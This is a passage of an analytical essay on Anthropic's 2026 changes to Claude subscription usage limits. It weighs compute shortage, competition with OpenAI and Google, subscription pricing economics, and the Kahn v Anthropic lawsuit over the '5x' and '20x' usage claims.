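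A reset can therefore restore up to half of one week's allowance, or 62.5 points with the weekly limit at 125 on the scale used earlier. The September change took away 25 points a week, so for a subscriber who uses the full allowance, one reset makes up for two and a half weeks of the cut. Three resets make up for seven and a half weeks, almost all the time that had passed since 14 September. But a reset restores only what someone has spent on Fable, and it does not change the weekly limit. Anthropic timed the offer to a product launch, so the offer is weak evidence about capacity.

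The pricing page at the end of November also advertised a new monthly grant of API credits, worth $100 on Max and $200 on Ultra, which developers can use to build their own software with Claude. At Opus 5.5 prices, $100 would pay for about 17 runs of the 100-step task described earlier. Not everyone will use the credits, but a company desperately short of compute would probably have offered something else.

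In August Anthropic had promised changes that would make subscribers feel they were getting more, with more "visibility and control" over their usage. The resets and the end of the five-hour limit give some subscribers more control over when they work, and the credits give them something extra. EconoTimes doesn't connect the Ultra change with the promise, so the link is an inference. Visibility improved less, because the pricing page still describes Max as five times Pro's weekly usage and Ultra as ten times. Anthropic could change the Pro allowance without changing those multiples.

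The weekly limits were therefore the ones Anthropic didn't visibly loosen, although more machines were on the way. Besides the capacity from SpaceX and Microsoft, Anthropic had said in May that its agreement with Amazon included nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026. That would add roughly a third to the best estimate for September, but a year-end target doesn't show how much was running by early December.

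Slower growth over the summer and more efficient models could also have freed up computing capacity. In that case, Anthropic would have loosened limits in October because customers were using less than it had prepared for. The quick recovery in sales that month counts against this explanation, though it may also have led Anthropic to leave the weekly limit unchanged.

### OpenAI changed its limits at the same times

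Competition may also explain much of the sequence. When Anthropic restricted peak hours in March, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, Axios reported. A day before the Ultra change in October, OpenAI doubled the usage allowance for Codex and ChatGPT Work on several of its more expensive plans, according to 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026). The head of Codex and ChatGPT joked under Anthropic's announcement that Anthropic should have introduced a 28-day reset period.

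In March, Anthropic and OpenAI moved in opposite directions, and OpenAI had capacity to offer unhappy customers. An industry-wide shortage should have affected both companies, so Anthropic's problem that spring was probably specific to Anthropic.

The two companies moved in the same direction in late August, when OpenAI brought back its five-hour limit on Codex, and again in late October. They could have been watching each other, or the same chip shortage and growth in agents could have affected both. Anthropic can't have designed the Ultra plan in response to an announcement made a day earlier, because it needed time to build a verification system and rename the plans. It could still have been planning for months to win back customers from OpenAI. It also had investors to think about, because it had filed its prospectus four days before the change and aimed to list in mid-November.

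Competition explains the May change less completely than the new capacity does. Anthropic already wanted to stop losing developers to OpenAI in April, but it kept the peak-hour restriction then. It dropped the restriction in May, on the day it announced 220,000 more GPUs.

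## Was the cut a price rise?

For subscribers who used their whole allowance, the September change raised the price of each unit of use by 20% compared with the summer, but that price was still 20% lower than before May. If the standard weekly limit is counted as 100 points, the $200 monthly plan cost $2.00 per point in the spring, $1.33 during the promotion and $1.60 from 14 September.

Paddo argues that "the limit is the price". A subscription fee is public and hard to change without a fuss, so a company that wants to charge more or less can change what the fee buys. Paddo counts five such moves in 2026. Three lowered the price: the end of the peak-hour rule, the doubled five-hour limit and the promotion itself. Anthropic partly reversed the fourth, its restriction on Fable 5, and only the September cut clearly raised the price. The argument explains how Anthropic changes its prices, but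 it doesn't show that the company was trying to raise them.

Anthropic can also change the price while leaving the limit the same. Zenken's *Claude Usage Limits Explained* (2026) notes that Opus 4.7, released in April, came with a new tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The new tokenizer could produce up to about a third more tokens from the same text, while the API price per token stayed the same. According to Scientific American, the head of Claude Code said earlier in the spring that Anthropic had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. Less thinking uses less compute per answer, but the answer may be worse.

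Claude subscriptions are what economists call a three-part tariff: a fixed fee, an allowance included in that fee, and a price per unit beyond the allowance. Cutting the allowance therefore did not raise the price for lighter users who never reach the new limit.

### What a full $200 plan is worth

The best public estimate comes from a Hacker News commenter quoted by paddo. He was paying $800 a month for four $200 accounts and thought he was getting about $12,000 of tokens at API rates, or $3,000 per account. Suppose he reached the summer limit on all four and used only Opus 5, which costs $11.50 at API prices for the 100-step task described earlier.

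| One $200 account, fully used for a month | Summer limit | Limit from 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Value at Opus 5 API prices | $3,000 | $2,500 |
| Number of 100-step tasks | 261 | 217 |
| Subscription fee per task | $0.77 | $0.92 |
| Price of the same tasks at Opus 5.5 API prices | $1,540 | $1,280 |

The last row uses the lower prices Anthropic listed in October. It assumes the allowance covers the same number of tokens on either model. If Anthropic deducts less for the cheaper model, the subscriber can do more tasks.

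The fee per task rose by only 15 cents, but getting the lost tasks back would cost much more. Anthropic sells extra usage at API rates, so the roughly 43 lost tasks would cost about $256 a month at Opus 5.5 prices, raising the bill from $200 to $456. A second $200 subscription would cost less and cover five times as many tasks, which may be why the commenter had several subscriptions.

Paddo acknowledges that the plan may be worth only eight times its fee at API rates, instead of fifteen. In that case the subscriber would lose about 23 tasks, which would cost $137 to replace.

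Anthropic's 2025 usage ranges allow a rough check of the commenter's estimate. The $200 plan then covered 24 to 40 hours of Opus a week. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, an hour of uninterrupted work cost about $14 at API prices. At that rate, the 2025 Opus hours were worth $1,500 to $2,500 a month, and a limit 25% higher would be worth $1,850 to $3,100. The commenter's estimate falls inside that range, but this may be partly luck, because the hours are for an older model and leave out the plan's Sonnet allowance, and some of the recorded sessions are from Codex.

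### What the same plan costs Anthropic

Anthropic's API prices are far higher than what it spends on running the model. In the first half of 2026, it spent about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, a fully used $200 plan would cost about $375 a month to serve, and Anthropic would lose $175.

The true cost is probably lower, because subscribers get their tokens at a discount. If they received $4 of use at API prices for each dollar they paid, the roughly $3.1 billion that subscriptions brought in during the half-year would have bought about $12.4 billion of use. Adding the $13.2 billion from everything else brings the total to about $25.6 billion. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion providing it, or a little over 9 cents per dollar of use. At that rate, full use of the plan would cost Anthropic about $235.

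Based on those two estimates, Anthropic's break-even point on a $200 subscriber is between 53% and 85% of the allowance. Most people use less than their full allowance, so the plan can be profitable overall while losing money on its heaviest users. The calculation leaves out research costs, which subscriptions also have to help pay.

Anthropic's heaviest subscribers probably cost more to serve than they paid, so the company could have had a reason to cut the allowance even with plenty of spare chips.

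### Did Anthropic want more money from subscribers?

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it lowered the limits. It had filed confidentially on 1 June, according to *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026). They expected a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion and listed pricing power among the reasons for Anthropic to go public before OpenAI. Anthropic therefore had an obvious reason to show investors that it could control the cost of serving its customers.

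The cut could not have improved Anthropic's finances much, though. Suppose, as before, that subscribers used half of the compute that served customers, and that half of their use came from people at the limit. Removing a sixth of those people's use would free about $110 million of compute a quarter, less than 1% of revenue. Anthropic had already committed to pay for most of its chips, so it would gain only if it found another use for the freed compute. The new limits also began too late to help much in the third quarter, when Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million instead of the forecast profit.

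Anthropic's treatment of outside tools is better evidence of a commercial motive. In the spring it stopped OpenClaw and some other third-party agent tools from using subscription allowances. These tools, often called harnesses, run the same kind of loop as Claude Code. In May Anthropic allowed them again, but Axios reports that it gave subscribers a separate monthly credit for them. The monthly API credits it had added to Max and Ultra by the end of November are also separate from the allowance.

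If Anthropic were only trying to save computing power, requests that need the same amount of work should be treated the same, whichever program sends them. The separate credit reserved the cheapest tokens for Anthropic's own products, where subscribers are less likely to switch to a rival model. Outside tools may also need more computing power, because some reuse cached text poorly and many run unattended. Anthropic said its changes were meant to support the ways most people use Claude.

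The sale of extra use also suggests that the cut was a price rise. In its July 2025 emails to subscribers on the $200 plan, quoted in *Kahn v Anthropic PBC Complaint* (2026), Anthropic offered more usage "at standard API rates" to anyone who reached the weekly limit. A lower limit therefore brings in revenue from subscribers who pay to keep working. The offer also shows that Anthropic would provide more computing power to customers who paid API rates.

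However, if Anthropic had wanted to raise prices, it could have let the promotion lapse, as its published terms allowed. The price per point would then have returned to $2.00 instead of being set at $1.60. According to Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan*, the company offers no standing discounts on individual plans, only occasional promotions. In September it made half of one such promotion a permanent price reduction.

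Eight days after the cut, Anthropic lowered its API prices when it released Opus 5.5. Lowering them would be odd during a general price rise. Anthropic may instead have been trying to narrow the gap between the subscription price and the API price.

Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter is weaker evidence. It suggests that the company didn't badly need subscribers' money in the spring, but by late August its managers could probably see that compute costs were rising faster than revenue.

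### How a shortage becomes a price

What a subscriber costs Anthropic depends on whether another customer is waiting for the same chips.

In the example above, the cut removed $500 a month of use, at API prices, from each fully used $200 account. Serving that use cost Anthropic perhaps $50 to $75, but if Anthropic was turning away API customers at the same hours, it was giving up as much as $500 in sales. The summer allowance could therefore have been affordable in May, when the SpaceX chips were arriving, and too generous in September, even if the cost of running a chip had not changed.

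A chip shortage and a wish for more revenue can lead to the same decision. Anthropic doesn't need to consider them separately, because the value of a scarce chip includes the revenue it could generate.

The two motives would lead to different decisions if Anthropic had many idle chips. It would have less reason to limit ordinary subscribers, since generous limits would cost little and help keep developers. It would still have some reason to limit the few subscribers whose usage costs more than their fee, and to sell them extra usage.

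### Raising the fee, capping use or slowing down

A seller with a fixed number of machines and too many customers can charge more, limit what each customer uses, or let everyone wait. Suppose its machines supply 100 units of work a day. It has 95 light users who need half a unit each and five heavy users who need 15 units each, so together they need 122.5.

A higher flat fee works badly here. Heavy users who stay will use as much as before, because each extra hour is still free. If only light users leave, 45 of the 95 have to go before the machines can serve everyone else. The company would lose almost half of its customers, mostly people with small budgets, to free capacity that the five heavy users could have freed by cutting back.

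A cap of 10.5 units brings the total to 100 without affecting the light users. The five heavy users lose 30% of what they wanted, and they may be the customers who know the product best and recommend it to their employers.

If the company does nothing, everyone's work takes about 22% longer. The delay hurts people waiting at their screens but hardly affects an agent left running overnight. It also hurts business customers on the same machines unless the company gives them priority.

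Charging everyone by the token would restrain heavy use more precisely than a cap. But the compute an agent needs for the same job can easily double from one attempt to the next, so subscribers' bills would be unpredictable.

Heim told Scientific American that AI companies currently prefer rate limits so that everybody can use the product. He expected higher prices to solve the shortage eventually. Rate limits also suit a company that expects new chips soon, because it can loosen them in a day and keep advertising the same $20 or $200 fee.

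### What rivals did in 2026

OpenAI mostly used its limits to attract Anthropic's customers. In May, when Anthropic moved outside tools to a separate credit, OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex, Axios reported. OpenAI brought back its five-hour limit in August, but in October it doubled allowances for its Pro 100, 200 and 500 plans and Business Premium, according to 智东西.

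Heim attributed OpenAI's more generous terms to its having more money and more compute. But OpenAI still had to make choices. In the spring it began closing Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using Codex each week rose to four million. Closing one product is another way to free chips for others, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to drop Sora.

GitHub, the code-hosting site owned by Microsoft, stopped accepting new sign-ups for its programming assistant, Copilot, in April because the demand for compute was unsustainable, according to *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (LongYield, 2026). This could point to a shortage, since a seller looking for more revenue doesn't usually turn customers away. But a company could also stop sign-ups while it works out a better price, if its flat fee doesn't cover what heavy users cost and it loses money on each new customer.

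Google both tightened and loosened limits on Antigravity, its coding tool, which also offers Claude models. In March, subscribers to its most expensive plan complained that Claude models were taking more than two days to become available again, although Google advertised a refresh every five hours and no weekly limit. Users in the forum thread *[Ultra] Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?* said Google then changed the plan's description from "No weekly rate limit" to "Highest weekly rate limits". By June, a subscriber posting in *I'm the only one happy with the limits?* had received a notice that Google was tripling the limits on the cheaper Pro plan. After upgrading, the subscriber struggled to use up a five-hour allowance with six projects running at once. These are a few users' experiences, and others in the forum were still complaining.

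A general shortage is a weaker explanation for Google's cap, since LongYield roughly estimates that Google had 15 to 20 GW of AI compute in May, several times as much as Anthropic. But much of that compute runs Google's other products. The March complaints were also about Claude, and Google may have had fewer chips or higher costs for serving it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all loosened some limits during the year. This fits changing capacity and competition better than a simple end to cheap introductory terms, which would have led companies to tighten the caps and keep them tight. But abundant chips probably wouldn't bring back unlimited plans, because a flat fee for agents needs some cap even without a shortage. Heim points out that someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider about ten times as much, while a heavy user of an ordinary online service costs little more than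 a light one.

Some of the cheapest terms do seem to have gone for good, such as the use of Fable within the $20 plan.

### The lawsuit over "5x" and "20x"

On 14 June 2026, subscriber Karl Kahn (not the journalist cited earlier) sued Anthropic in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He wants to represent other buyers of the $100 and $200 plans, which Anthropic advertised as giving "5x" and "20x" more usage than Pro. His lawyers used the hours in Anthropic's July 2025 emails to calculate that the plans gave only 3.5 and 6 times as much weekly Sonnet use as Pro. Anthropic had sent each subscriber the figures for only one plan, so few people could have compared the plans themselves.

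Anthropic's Max plans offered 5 or 20 times Pro's five-hour allowance, but their weekly allowances were not raised by the same multiples. Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Max in April 2025 and added weekly limits that August. By the ratios in the complaint, a week on the $200 plan held only 30% as many full five-hour sessions as a week on Pro. Karl Kahn found that one full session could use up 15% of his weekly allowance, and at that rate he could fill fewer than seven sessions a week.

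The complaint also objects to a "Save 50%" label that Anthropic put on the $200 plan. The table shows how much the amount of usage included in Pro costs on each plan.

| Plan | If "5x" and "20x" applied to the month | At the weekly Sonnet hours of July 2025 | At the weekly multiples advertised since 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Max 5x, now Max, $100 | $20 | $29 | $20 |
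| Max 20x, now Ultra, $200 | $10 | $33 | $20 |

The most expensive plan saved subscribers money per unit of use only if the plans' usage multiples applied to the whole month. Under the weekly hours allowed in 2025, its subscribers paid the most for each unit of weekly use.

EconoTimes reports that the new plan names left the weekly allowances unchanged. If so, the expensive plans' real multiples of Pro's allowance must have risen earlier, after July 2025, from 3.5 and 6 to the 5 and 10 that 林 confirms from Anthropic's help pages. Anthropic could have raised them by giving the expensive plans more or by giving Pro less. The old hours may also be a poor guide, since they refer to a single model.

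An expanded complaint followed on 8 September, and the case now has a second plaintiff, Solomon Smith. Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that buyers should understand the multiples as applying to each session and that its website disclosed the limits. It also said it had "never promised" fixed usage rates, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

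Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ruled on 6 November that most of the dispute could continue. In the *Order on Motion to Dismiss*, he called the advertising "plausibly misleading", because people who pay by the month could reasonably expect the multiples to apply to the month. The page explaining that the multiples applied to sessions was two links away from the main sales pages. At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so he did not find that Anthropic had misled anyone.

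The claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract survived, as did Smith's claim under a California consumer law. Tse dismissed Karl Kahn's claim under the same law because Kahn had not shown that he used Claude for personal purposes. Tse also dismissed claims under two other state laws, on unfair business practices and false advertising.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* that Tse also rejected a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits during billing periods. That claim is the one most relevant to the September cut, so for now the case offers little support to subscribers who think the cut itself was unlawful. The case is mainly relevant to the idea that the limit is the price, because Tse accepted that a monthly fee can imply a monthly quantity.

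The plaintiffs had until 2 December to amend the dismissed claims. If they did not, Anthropic had to answer the current complaint by 16 December, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026).

### Did customers leave?

Angry subscribers often said they would leave. When a Claude Code product manager announced the separate credit for outside tools in May, Axios found replies from people who claimed to be switching to Codex. These replies are better evidence of anger than of cancellations, because people who stay have little reason to post.

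Subscription revenue grew in the third quarter, with no sign that subscribers left in large numbers over the summer. But the new limits came so late in the quarter that many subscribers would not have reached their next renewal before it ended. The rise in Anthropic's run-rate revenue in October doesn't show whether subscribers left either, because most of it comes from businesses that pay by the token.

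Cancellations may also be the wrong measure of how customers reacted. Paddo argues that the July dispute over Fable 5 led professionals to add subscriptions more than drop them, and that many now have three or four AI plans. When they reach a Claude limit, they move the rest of their work to a Codex plan they already pay for.

In the short run, Anthropic benefits when developers move some of their work from Claude Code to a second tool. It keeps the $200 fee and uses less compute while chips are scarce. Later, it risks losing subscribers if developers find that the second tool is good enough and stop renewing Claude.
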